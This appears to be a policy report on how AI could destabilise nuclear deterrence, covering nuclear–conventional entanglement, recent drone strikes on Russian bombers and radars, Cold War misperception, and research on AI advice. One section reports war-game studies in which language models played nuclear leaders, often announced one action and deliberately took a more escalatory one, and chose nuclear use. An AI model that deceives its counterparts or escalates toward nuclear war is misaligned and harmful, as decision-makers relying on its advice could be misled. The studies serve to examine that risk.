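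The attack is therefore strong evidence that cheap conventional weapons can destroy nuclear-capable bombers in the open, but weak evidence about AI. People did the hardest part, which was getting the drones close to the bases. AI would matter more in a second attempt against heavier jamming, because a drone that could recognise its target by itself would need no signal. Russia already puts tyres on its bombers' wings, which TWZ says is meant to confuse weapons that steer by matching images.

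### When one satellite serves both kinds of force

Several of the Tu-95MS bombers were carrying conventional cruise missiles for use against Ukraine, so Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to attack them, although they also have a nuclear mission. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, explains in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) how this kind of entanglement could cause a nuclear war that nobody intended. His main example is early-warning systems.

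American early-warning satellites detect missile launches, both to warn of a nuclear attack and to alert defences against conventional missiles. In a war with the United States over Taiwan, China might attack these satellites to help its conventional missiles get through. That would also make it harder for the United States to detect a nuclear launch.

American leaders might wrongly conclude that China had blinded them because a nuclear attack was coming, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Even if they expected no nuclear attack yet, they might worry that if one came later, they would lack the sensors to find and destroy Chinese missiles. They would then feel pressure to act while they still could, which Acton calls the "damage-limitation window".

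Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, describe what might follow. The United States might attack the weapons threatening its remaining satellites, perhaps deeper inside China than it had struck before. It might also threaten nuclear use, as its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did for attacks on command and warning systems. Chinese leaders could then fear for their own nuclear missiles and disperse them, which the United States could mistake for preparation to fire. Each government could see its own steps as defensive.

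Acton added a preface to correct readers who took the damage-limitation window to mean that the United States could disarm Russia or China. He thinks it cannot do this now or in the foreseeable future. But American leaders might not understand how badly such an attack would go, and so might be reluctant to lose the option. His argument fits Lalwani and Winter-Levy's view that retaliation will survive, and it also gives a reason to worry about leaders who believe otherwise.

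Russia could make a similar mistake. Its early-warning radars also track objects in space, so the United States might attack them to protect its own satellites. If the United States destroyed Russia's warning satellites, Acton and colleagues think Moscow might start preparing its intercontinental missiles for launch. Russia could then fire them at very short notice if its radars failed or detected an attack.

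Acton made this argument without relying on AI, but AI could make such attacks more tempting. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) explains that a warning system becomes a target when it becomes useful in conventional war. For example, satellites would probably be the best way to detect the launch of long-range glide weapons. If the United States deploys conventional glide weapons, it will have a new reason to attack Russian satellites that may have played no part in conventional war before. Acton expects better warning technology to add to the danger in the same way. Software that extracted information useful in conventional war from nuclear warning sensors would be one such improvement.

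### Missiles that can carry either warhead

Entanglement can also affect the missiles. According to Acton and colleagues, China's DF-26 intermediate-range missile reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. A satellite image cannot show which warhead a missile is carrying.

Suppose a country has 100 such launchers, 20 of them with nuclear warheads, and its enemy attacks launchers at random to stop the conventional ones. If the enemy destroys 10, it has about a 90 per cent chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher, and on average it destroys two. If AI helps it find and destroy 50, it destroys 10 nuclear launchers on average, half the country's nuclear force of this type. The country would not know whether the enemy had aimed at its nuclear launchers.

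AI might find clues, such as extra guards or different radio traffic, that distinguish nuclear launchers from conventional ones. An attacker could use those clues to avoid nuclear missiles, but it could also use them to destroy those missiles first, and the victim would have good reason to fear that.

The same confusion could arise at sea. Acton and colleagues point out that a country may be unable to tell whether an enemy is hunting its attack submarines, its missile submarines or both. They expect navies to use uncrewed underwater vehicles more aggressively because no crew is at risk. If AI made these vehicles more independent, these ambiguous encounters would probably become more common, even if the vehicles could not follow a missile submarine for long.

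### Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars

Ukraine has already attacked the kind of system Acton wrote about. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang 2024) reports that Ukrainian drones attacked a site at Armavir in southern Russia on 22 May 2024, and satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of its two radars. Within days, another attack targeted a radar at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Images showed signs of fire around the site but no visible damage to the radar. The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* described the Armavir attack as apparently the first on a site linked to Russia's strategic defence.

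Ukrainian officials said Russia used the radars to watch their forces. Acton doubted this, calculating that the radar at Armavir could help detect Ukrainian ballistic missiles only if they were aimed at a narrow part of southern Ukraine that includes Crimea, and could detect drones and aircraft only in unlikely circumstances. Ukraine had first fired American ballistic missiles at an airfield in Crimea the month before, so it may have had a conventional reason to attack Armavir. The conventional reason for attacking the radar at Orsk, which faces Kazakhstan, would have been far weaker.

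American officials told Ukraine they were concerned that Russia might think someone was trying to weaken its ability to detect a nuclear attack. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia needs the radars to warn of nuclear attacks by other countries, above all the United States. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated that Washington had known about the attacks on the radars or even directed them. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, threatened an "asymmetrical response".

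Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. It had satellites and other radars, and there was no wider American attack to suggest that a first strike was coming. In a war between Russia and the United States, the same damage could look much more alarming, especially if several radars were knocked out on the same day. SIPRI describes the drones that Ukraine has used against bomber bases and warning radars as AI-enabled, but doesn't say what the AI did.

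Ukraine has since attacked other Russian space facilities. Censor.NET's *"Dubna" space communications centre in Moscow Region has been struck again* (2026) reports that Ukraine hit a satellite communications centre more than 500 kilometres from the border on 30 June 2026. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Russia used the centre for reconnaissance and to coordinate its troops in Ukraine, and that Ukraine had recently attacked four such centres. He did not mention a nuclear role, but the more communications sites Ukraine hits, the greater the chance that one of them also serves Russia's nuclear forces.

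### Cyber attacks on shared networks

Intruders can enter a computer network to steal information or to damage the network, and its owner may be unable to tell which. Acton and colleagues warn that a state might think code written only for spying is a weapon, or that a cyber attack meant to win a conventional war is an attempt to disable its nuclear forces. They think China is especially worried about this.

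SIPRI gives the example of a state using AI in a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. The victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack, even if the attacker wanted only to disrupt conventional operations. If AI made intrusions faster and more numerous, the victim would have to judge the intent behind more of them during a war, with less time for each.

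Defenders can use AI too. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is adding AI to the cyber defences of its nuclear command and control. Acton thinks cyber defence could improve relative to attack, which would reduce the danger, though he expects new technology to increase the risks of entanglement overall. But the owner of a well-protected network could still misread an intrusion it found.

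### Russia's 2024 doctrine

Russia's nuclear doctrine reflects its fear of conventional air attack. SIPRI reports that the version approved in November 2024 puts more emphasis on "aerospace attacks" as a reason for using nuclear weapons, and explicitly includes drones alongside aircraft and missiles. SIPRI attributes this to Russian concern about the growing number of drone attacks during the war in Ukraine.

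Russia will not necessarily respond to drones with nuclear weapons. The doctrine allows but does not require nuclear use after a massive attack crosses the border, and Russian leaders decide what counts as massive. The drones that destroyed the bombers in 2025 took off inside Russia, so they never crossed the border in flight. The attacks of June 2026 came closer to the doctrine's wording. ABC News' *Ukraine hits Moscow satellite center in large overnight drone attack* (2026) reports that Russia claimed to have shot down at least 419 drones in one night.

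Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either attack, so a rival might conclude that the doctrine is a bluff. That would be risky, because Russia's response to Ukrainian drones is weak evidence of how it would respond to a NATO attack on the same bases. SIPRI expects AI-enabled conventional weapons to push states to broaden the conditions under which they would use nuclear weapons, and thinks this leaves rivals more room to misjudge where the limits are.

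Russian scholars have warned about this for years. In *Entanglement*, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov argue that even a local conventional war could escalate rapidly into a global nuclear one without anyone intending it. They say politicians and military experts, including Russian ones, underestimate the danger because they believe escalation would be deliberate.

### India and Pakistan in 2025

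Unlike in the war in Ukraine, both sides had nuclear weapons in the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan. Pakistan kept its response conventional even though India had struck bases suspected of having nuclear missions.

SIPRI identifies some features of India and Pakistan's situation that raise the risk of nuclear use and others that lower it. Because the countries are neighbours, their leaders would have little time to decide, but a country that used nuclear weapons could suffer from the fallout itself. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but Pakistan has not. India also usually stores its warheads apart from its launchers, which makes a launch by mistake less likely because the weapons would take longer to fire.

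It is unclear how much AI contributed to either side's targeting. The bases were fixed, so India did not need AI to find them. The case supports the limited conclusion that a nuclear-armed state can absorb some conventional strikes on bases with nuclear missions. A longer war in which India's software kept finding Pakistani mobile launchers would be far more dangerous, because Pakistan would be losing weapons it relies on for retaliation and might not know how many it had left.

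### AI targeting in the Iran war

The United States used AI much more directly in its 2026 war with Iran. Scharre and Depp report that AI supported intelligence analysis and planning. They say putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to these uses and to office work.

Iran has no nuclear weapons, so it could not respond to AI-assisted targeting with a nuclear attack. The war is evidence that military staff now use AI to analyse intelligence and plan operations, the stage at which attacks on entangled forces would begin. SIPRI distinguishes software that organises information, predicts what will happen or recommends a course of action. Any of these types could fail to account for a target's nuclear importance. For example, a program that ranked Chinese radars by how much their loss would help American aircraft might put a nuclear warning radar near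 the top of its list. Planners would have to consider the risk of escalation themselves or build it into the program.

### What the absence of nuclear use is worth

Ukraine has struck Russian radars and bombers, and India has struck Pakistani bases, but none of these attacks led to nuclear use. This is evidence against the idea that any conventional attack on nuclear-capable forces will cause a nuclear war. Leaders in Moscow and Islamabad had reasons to escalate but chose other responses.

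But three cases cannot rule out a substantial risk. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear use, there would still have been a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) that all three ended without it.

The cases were also milder than the war that worries Acton. Each attack affected a small part of the victim's nuclear forces or warning system, and neither Russia nor Pakistan was about to lose the war. Ukraine could not follow its attacks with a nuclear strike. In a war between the United States and China, either side could, and each might strike the other's satellites, radars, submarines and mobile missiles in the same week for conventional reasons. There has never been such a war, so nobody knows how either government would interpret those attacks.

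### Losing too fast

AI could also make nuclear war more likely without any attack on nuclear forces. SIPRI notes that a state with weaker conventional forces may be more willing to use nuclear weapons to stop a major offensive or press its enemy to end the war. If AI lets the stronger side find targets and coordinate its forces much faster, the weaker side could reach that point sooner. Its leaders might also think less carefully. Horowitz says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that speed makes people rely more on fast, intuitive judgement, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished from slow, deliberate reasoning.

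Horowitz also gives the main objection, which is that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat. Scenarios for nuclear use often begin with a state's conventional forces failing, so planners already expect leaders to be under great stress and short of time. He concludes that even a rapid conventional defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence.

This is a good reply to the claim that AI would create a wholly new danger. A government that has planned for defeat is less likely to panic when it comes, and an enemy that knows about those plans has a reason to stop before pushing it too far. But defeat is still dangerous because some of the plans call for nuclear use. If AI makes rapid defeats more common, leaders will more often have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

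A faster war could also leave a government too little time for the steps it planned to take before using nuclear weapons. Suppose it expects to hold out for ten days if its army starts to collapse, and needs four of those days to warn the enemy, consult its allies and seek a ceasefire. If AI helps the enemy win in three days, the government has to skip some of those steps or take them before it knows that it is losing.

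Horowitz acknowledges that a purely conventional war could put nuclear systems at risk if nuclear and conventional forces share command networks. Even if a losing government had planned for a conventional defeat, it might then be unsure whether its orders would still reach its missiles, and would have a reason to decide early whether to launch them.

AI might also help a weaker defender avoid that position. Acton points out that NATO has few forces near the Baltic states and would need time to send more if Russia invaded. To gain that time, the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems. Acton thinks larger NATO forces in the region would reduce the need for such strikes, although Russia would find the buildup provocative. AI-guided defences that could stop an invasion near the border might similarly give the United States less reason to attack command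 systems that Russia also uses to control its nuclear forces.

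## How states could misread each other's AI advantage

One government can misread another in three ways. Misperception is a wrong belief about what a rival can do or intends to do. Miscommunication happens when one side misses the other's signal or doesn't believe it. Miscalculation is a wrong estimate of what an action will lead to. All three occurred in the dispute over the American nuclear missiles that NATO began deploying in Western Europe in late 1983.

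The misperception was about the range of one of these missiles, the Pershing II. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government partly declassified in 2015, Warsaw Pact sources credited the missile with a range of 2,500 kilometres, enough to hit command posts around Moscow with little or no warning. Its real range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites in West Germany.

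Soviet officials also said, in public and in private, that they feared an American first strike, but two American intelligence estimates in 1984 dismissed such statements as "propaganda". The estimates said that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". The board later concluded that the evidence had never supported such a confident judgement.

Soviet officials wrongly expected a pressure campaign to keep the missiles out of Europe. They had promised their allies that it would, but the deployments went ahead, as Miles (2020) recounts in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. The campaign also made any real Soviet fear harder to believe, because American officials had good reason to suspect that each alarming statement was part of it.

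### What a rival can see

AI makes these errors more likely because much of what it adds is invisible to rivals. A rival can photograph and count satellites, radars and interceptor fields, but it sees nothing new when a state improves its search for launchers by running better software on images it already collects.

In the earlier example of launchers among similar trucks, a software update that cut the share of trucks wrongly flagged from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise the share of alarms that were real from about 9 per cent to nearly half. The satellites, their orbits and their pictures would stay the same. The satellites' owner could also run the new software on years of stored images to learn how the launchers usually operate.

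Bracken draws a comparison with American car insurers, which offer discounts to customers who install an app that reads their phone's location. An insurer can use that data to work out how fast a customer drives, and whether the customer or a teenage child is at the wheel. An onlooker can't tell how much the insurer knows by looking at the car or the phone.

A rival that sees a state's equipment can overestimate what it can do. In the earlier example of missile defence, an average of 7.6 warheads out of ten got through if the software couldn't recognise decoys, and 3.1 if it screened out most of them. A rival can count the interceptors but can't tell which figure applies. A cautious planner would assume the lower one and order more missiles, even if the software didn't work.

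Software also makes intentions harder to read. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is, and that states would find it particularly difficult to signal that a software failure was an accident. Suppose a fault sends an uncrewed underwater vehicle into a missile submarine's patrol area. The submarine's owner might think the vehicle was hunting it, and would have little reason to believe the other state's explanation.

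Wars and tests eventually correct most false beliefs about weapons, but nobody can test a disarming strike on a real enemy, so two governments could hold opposite beliefs about the same search system for years. Their information would also go out of date quickly. Bracken writes that a new technology's performance is highly uncertain at first, and that rivals soon copy or counter any advantage.

### Hiding, boasting and proving

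A state with software that is good at finding a rival's launchers has a strong reason to hide it, since a rival that knew would move its launchers differently or build better decoys. A state whose software doesn't work may prefer to boast about it, because even a suspected ability to threaten a rival's weapons can give it bargaining power.

A rival's silence or boasting is poor evidence of whether its AI system works. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival's system works. It expects a rival with a working system to stay silent 90 per cent of the time, and one with a useless system to stay silent 80 per cent of the time. If the rival says nothing, the government should raise its estimate from 20 to 22 per cent. If the rival boasts, the government should lower its estimate to about 11 per cent, because it thinks a rival with a useless system is twice as likely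 to boast. But if it thought a rival with a working system was twice as likely to boast, the same boast would raise its estimate to 33 per cent.

A state could prove that it can find a rival's launchers by sending the rival a list of where they were that morning. The rival would move them, and its engineers would try to work out how the other side had found them. The rival couldn't tell whether the list came from software or a spy, so it might fix the wrong weakness. Because the most convincing signal would also do the most to weaken the advantage, a state serious about a disarming strike would be the least likely to send it.

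### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Governments can misjudge their own systems as well as their rivals'. Horowitz describes three periods in the life of a new technology that differ in how well users' trust matches its performance. In the early "hype period," he sees danger mainly from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, he attributes the 2003 shootdowns of friendly aircraft by American Patriot missile batteries to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe.

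He also cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people did a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. The people who had the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its advice when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

Both mistakes could affect a search for mobile launchers. Analysts might mistake a decoy for a launcher because the software flagged it, or stop looking in places where the software found nothing. The attacker would waste a warhead on the decoy, but a launcher that nobody looked for could still fire. Leaders who received the analysts' report might be even less likely to question it. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it, and a president may have only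 that much.

Horowitz considers this early period the most dangerous for stability. Armed forces might trust algorithms too much for early warning, or take more risks in a crisis because they believe AI gives them a surveillance advantage.

Users may trust a system less than it deserves. Horowitz gives the example of leading Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading ones were available. Distrust makes a leader less likely to rely on search software for an attack, but it might also lead officers to ignore good software that identifies a reported missile launch as an error. Horowitz still thinks a little distrust could help guard against automation bias.

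With enough experience, expectations of an AI system come to match its performance, which Horowitz calls calibration. He expects the fewest mistakes at this stage. But calibration removes only the danger that comes from error. If a system really could find nearly all of a rival's launchers, a rival that judged it accurately would have good reason to be afraid. Horowitz accepts that some uses of AI would probably weaken some countries' second strikes if they worked as well as strategists imagine.

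His model is a way of organising the problem, not a forecast based on nuclear data. He notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of hype. Software changes much faster than rifles did. Officers who had learned the limits of one version might have to learn them afresh after a major update, so an armed force could become overconfident many times.

The model also describes only one group of users, while deterrence depends on at least two governments, which may not go through the periods at the same time. If one government is overconfident in its system and its rival dismisses that system, the rival won't prepare for an attack that the first government now thinks will succeed. If the first government distrusts its system but the rival fears it, the rival may adopt launch on warning to guard against an attack that the first government would never try.

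### Which states take more risks

Horowitz argues that the less a state trusts its second strike, the more likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. A state that is sure its submarines will survive gains little from faster but less reliable software, but one that fears losing its leaders and missiles in the first minutes of a war may accept a higher risk of error to improve its chance of retaliating. Such a state may also refuse to promise that a person will always make the launch decision.

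Horowitz suggests that this may be one reason why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI into core nuclear tasks, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. The Russian example fits only partly, because Russia has the world's largest stockpile. He attributes this interest to Russia's weaker conventional forces, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He also thinks authoritarian leaders may want automation because they don't trust their own soldiers to obey a launch order. These explanations would be hard to separate in a case like North Korea, which has both a small arsenal and an authoritarian government. Horowitz calls his claim an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer.

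A state could make its rival more dangerous by exaggerating its own AI. If the rival believed the exaggeration, it would trust its second strike less and might automate more of its warning or launch system. The state that exaggerated would then face missiles more likely to launch by mistake.

### A Soviet computer program that looked for an attack

The Soviet Union used a computer program to judge an enemy's advantage decades before modern AI. It was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for a surprise nuclear missile attack, and *The National Interest* article *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates it to 1979. The program was based on the belief that the United States might be tempted to strike first if it ever gained "decisive, overall superiority".

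Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* uses the advisory board's report to explain how the program worked. The KGB, the Soviet security service, gave it a database of more than 40,000 weighted elements, and it scored Soviet power as a percentage of American power. KGB analysts considered a score of 60 safe, 70 desirable and 40 critical. According to the board, the program would warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive attack on the United States might be justified.

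The score depended on elements and weights that people had chosen, so it was less objective than it looked. If one reasonable set of weights gave 58 and another gave 62, analysts would judge the Soviet Union to be in danger or safe depending on which set they used. The score also measured relative power, not whether American leaders intended to attack. The designers had assumed that enough superiority would tempt those leaders, although the United States had not attacked the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons.

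The KGB also looked for direct signs of an attack. According to the Nuclear Museum, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a secret meeting in May 1981 that the Reagan administration was preparing for a possible pre-emptive nuclear strike, and announced an intelligence programme, RYaN, to detect it. Unredacted's *From the CIA's "A Cold War Conundrum" by Benjamin Fisher* (2014) reports that the KGB received money for 300 new posts for this work. The East German records it describes hint that officers in the KGB and the Stasi, East Germany's security service, had doubts about the programme.

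The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes a KGB catalogue from 1984 and 1985 with 292 indicators of a possible surprise attack. Many concerned activity around government buildings in Washington, including the White House car park. A list this long will almost always produce something to report. If each indicator had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary month, about 15 would appear each month on average.

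Modern software could read far more documents and images than the KGB could, and might recognise that a full car park usually means a long meeting. But Horowitz points out that there are too few real nuclear attacks to train a warning system on, so engineers have to use simulated ones. People would have to decide in advance what preparations for an attack look like, as they did for VRYAN.

### The dispute over 1983

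On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Miles quotes a senior KGB officer telling the head of the Stasi that Soviet authorities had been certain it was a spy plane. Two months later NATO held Able Archer 83, which rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the exercise's scenario, Soviet troops had invaded West Germany using chemical weapons.

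The board found that the Soviet Union responded with measures the United States had previously seen only in real crises, such as putting its air forces in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Some American aircraft crews had practised taxiing out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The board thought key Soviet leaders truly feared a first strike, and that the United States might have unintentionally placed relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, quotes the board's judgement that some Soviet forces appeared to be preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO attack.

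In December 1983, a CIA analysis described by the National Security Archive asserted that Moscow was "playing up" the risk of war and did not expect a military confrontation soon. A later CIA (1997) study leaned toward the view that Soviet fears were genuine.

Miles, a historian, disputes that Able Archer nearly caused a war. Using archives from former Warsaw Pact countries, he argues that Warsaw Pact members watched the exercise calmly and that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" at the time. In July 1981, two months after announcing RYaN, Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Miles accepts that people in the West came to believe that war had been close, and that many Western documents support this belief.

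Some of the disagreement comes from treating Soviet leaders' fear of growing American superiority as proof that they expected an attack during Able Archer itself. The evidence for the fear is strong, and Miles's own evidence is consistent with it. In June 1983 Andropov warned Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, that war could come "through miscalculation". The evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack during the exercise is much weaker. The KGB's catalogue of 292 indicators dates from after the exercise, which fits Miles's view that RYaN was still at an early stage. But the board reported that the KGB had already told its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack, and the FBI had noticed more Soviet interest in American war plans from 1982. RYaN could have reflected real fear without being able to give reliable warning.

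The board reviewed hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews, and archives in several countries have since opened to historians, but historians still disagree about what a group of leaders believed during one week of November 1983. A government trying to judge during a crisis how much its rival feared or trusted an AI system would have far less evidence, and perhaps only hours to weigh it.

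The United States may also have fed Soviet fears by accident. The FBI told the board that American agencies had sometimes given double agents material about military plans that could suggest the United States was planning a first strike. Attempts to deceive a rival's AI could backfire similarly. For example, a state might plant false radio traffic to hide its launchers, and the rival's warning software might treat the unusual traffic as preparation for an attack.

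### A survey of British MPs and the public

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested how people react to a threat that a machine would carry out. A sample of British Members of Parliament and two samples of the public read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries, including Britain, not to take certain military actions to help Estonia. The study randomly assigned some respondents to read a vague threat that did not mention nuclear weapons, some to read an explicit nuclear threat, and some to read that an automated system would carry out the nuclear threat.

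The explicit threats were more credible than the vague ones, and respondents were more willing to give in to them. All three samples provided some evidence that automation made a nuclear threat more credible, more effective or both, though Schwartz and Horowitz call it "somewhat inconsistent". Their explanation is that a leader might back down from a suicidal threat, but the irrationality of carrying it out would not stop a computer. They state the finding more firmly in a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), and warn that states may be tempted to build automated nuclear systems for coercion.

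The threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the vague threat, the automated one made the public see Russia as more dangerous, and made them more willing to increase military spending and less willing to support nuclear disarmament. The public also thought accidental nuclear use was more likely with an automated threat than with one that did not involve automation, but MPs did not. A government that consulted only its own officials might therefore misjudge how the public in the country it threatened would react.

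In a real crisis, the target would have to decide whether the automated system existed. Because nobody can directly observe autonomy, a state could claim to have such a system when it didn't, and a rival could wrongly dismiss a real one as a bluff. The experiment shows that belief in automation can change how people respond to a threat, but it doesn't show how a government would come to hold that belief.

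### Simulated crises between language models

Armed forces and intelligence agencies are exploring AI as a source of advice, and that advice could become another cause of error. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of different models played six crisis games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

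On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

| Model | Games in which it went at least as far as tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
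| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Each model played 13 games, but the percentages are out of 14 because they count both sides of its game against itself. The figures for full nuclear war therefore represent one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Both of GPT-5.2's cases came from a rule Payne added to simulate accidents. With a small probability, the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, so its opponent saw what looked like a deliberate choice.

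The announcements were unreliable as well. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72 to 75 per cent of the time, but Gemini did so only half the time. Claude usually kept to its announcements when little was at stake, but once a crisis had become severe, most of its actions went further than announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration" in its written assessment, although Claude's reasoning showed that it was deliberate. The board had warned in 1990 of a similar error it called mirror-imaging, which means assuming that adversaries think as we do.

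Wrong forecasts decided some games. In one game with a deadline, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12 when it interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In two other games, Gemini's forecasts cited GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack. One of those forecasts included the possibility that this pattern of restraint might hide a real strike.

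Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering in any of the 21 games. Human leaders might behave differently, because the models faced no real consequences and the simulation counted wins and losses, which may have made concessions less attractive. Payne says researchers should use such simulations only if they check them against known patterns of human reasoning.

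### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested more models with simpler questions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crisis escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences that increased the pressure. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, shuffling the order of the answer choices, and collected about 380,000 responses.

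In the escalation scenarios, models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The rate of choosing either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by about 4 to 8 percentage points.

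The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked once could give a president a recommendation that the same software would not repeat if asked again. Gemini was the most consistent model in escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

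The rate of nuclear threats or use also depended on the country the model advised, averaging 31 per cent across models for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some states do threaten nuclear use earlier than others. But a planner who used such a model to predict North Korea's behaviour could not tell whether the prediction reflected good knowledge of North Korea or only the way people write about it.

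The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than officials. Models must also choose from a fixed list, with no option to ask for more information or consult an ally. When the researchers let models reject the list in a small sample of prompts, the models did so in 19 per cent of the escalation responses, usually to combine options or add conditions.

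None of these three studies measures what leaders believe about disarming a rival. The British respondents judged a threat meant to keep NATO out of a war in Estonia, not a report that software had found an enemy's missiles. One of Payne's scenarios comes closer because it involves fear of a first strike. In that scenario, Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of full nuclear war, by the fourth turn, but this was one game played by a language model. The benchmark included no questions about finding enemy launchers.

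To measure such beliefs, researchers could tell officials that an AI system reports finding a certain share of an enemy's launchers. They would vary the share and the evidence for it, then ask how many warheads the officials would expect the enemy to fire back after a first strike. They would also need to ask a second group, playing the enemy, what it thought the first group believed, because each side's fear of attack depends partly on how it thinks the other side rates its own chances in a first strike.

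## How threatened states respond, and what rivals could agree

A government that fears its missiles are vulnerable can act before it knows whether its rival's AI works. It can build more weapons, disperse the ones it has, prepare to launch on warning, let more officers order a launch, or sabotage the rival's AI. Any of these might help preserve its ability to retaliate, but some take years and others make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

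### Windows of vulnerability

An attacker can use a new ability only until the defender adapts. Strategists call this period a window of vulnerability. Counting from the day the attacker starts work, its length is roughly:

time the defender takes to notice + time it takes to adapt − time the attacker needs

If the result is zero or less, the window never opens.

The phrase became common in the late 1970s, when some American strategists feared that accurate Soviet missiles could soon destroy most Minuteman silos. A presidential commission answered in 1983 that planners should not judge the silos in isolation, because American submarines and bombers could still retaliate.

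Submarines could stay vulnerable for years before a state could replace them. Pimpale estimated that making a rival's submarines vulnerable would take two to four years and that building new ones would take at least five to seven. The rival would therefore be exposed for one to five years if it noticed the effort at once, and for three to seven if it noticed two years late. Decoys and new patrol routes could shorten that period.

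Missile defence gives rivals more notice because they can watch it being built. China began digging its three new silo fields in March 2020, almost five years before Trump ordered Golden Dome. By the end of 2025, the Pentagon thought China had loaded about a third of the silos. If China had waited for Trump's order and then worked at the same pace, a missile defence built in the three to five years that Pimpale expects could have been ready before China had loaded that many silos.

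Rivals get the least warning of improvements in search software, because an attacker might need only months to make them and nothing visible would change. Missile crews therefore have to practise hiding before there is any evidence that they need to. If MacDonald is right that simple changes in how crews operate can protect launchers, this costs little money, but crews need discipline to keep it up for years against a threat that nobody has seen.

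A temporary advantage can cause a war that neither side planned. Leaders of the stronger state may feel they must use it before it disappears. Leaders of the weaker state may decide to settle a dispute by force before their rival gains it.

### How much faster AI could make a difference

According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), leading technologists warned in July 2026 that the industry could be close to automating AI research, which might then speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. These technologists know the technology well, but their forecast is about AI research, not submarines or interceptors.

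Suppose automation made the leader's research ten times faster. In seven months, Pimpale's figure for the present American lead, the leader would make nearly six years of progress at today's pace. A rival that automated its own research seven months later would be far behind for a while, but it would reach each new design seven months after the leader. If factories needed three years to turn a design into interceptors, the rival would have had that design for almost two and a half years before the interceptors were ready.

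Fast AI progress is therefore most dangerous where software alone would be enough. Fast progress would also matter more if the lead grew, as Pimpale thinks it could. American limits on selling advanced chips to China might widen it. The American lead in chips already adds to Chinese worries about whether the country's nuclear forces would survive an attack, according to Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

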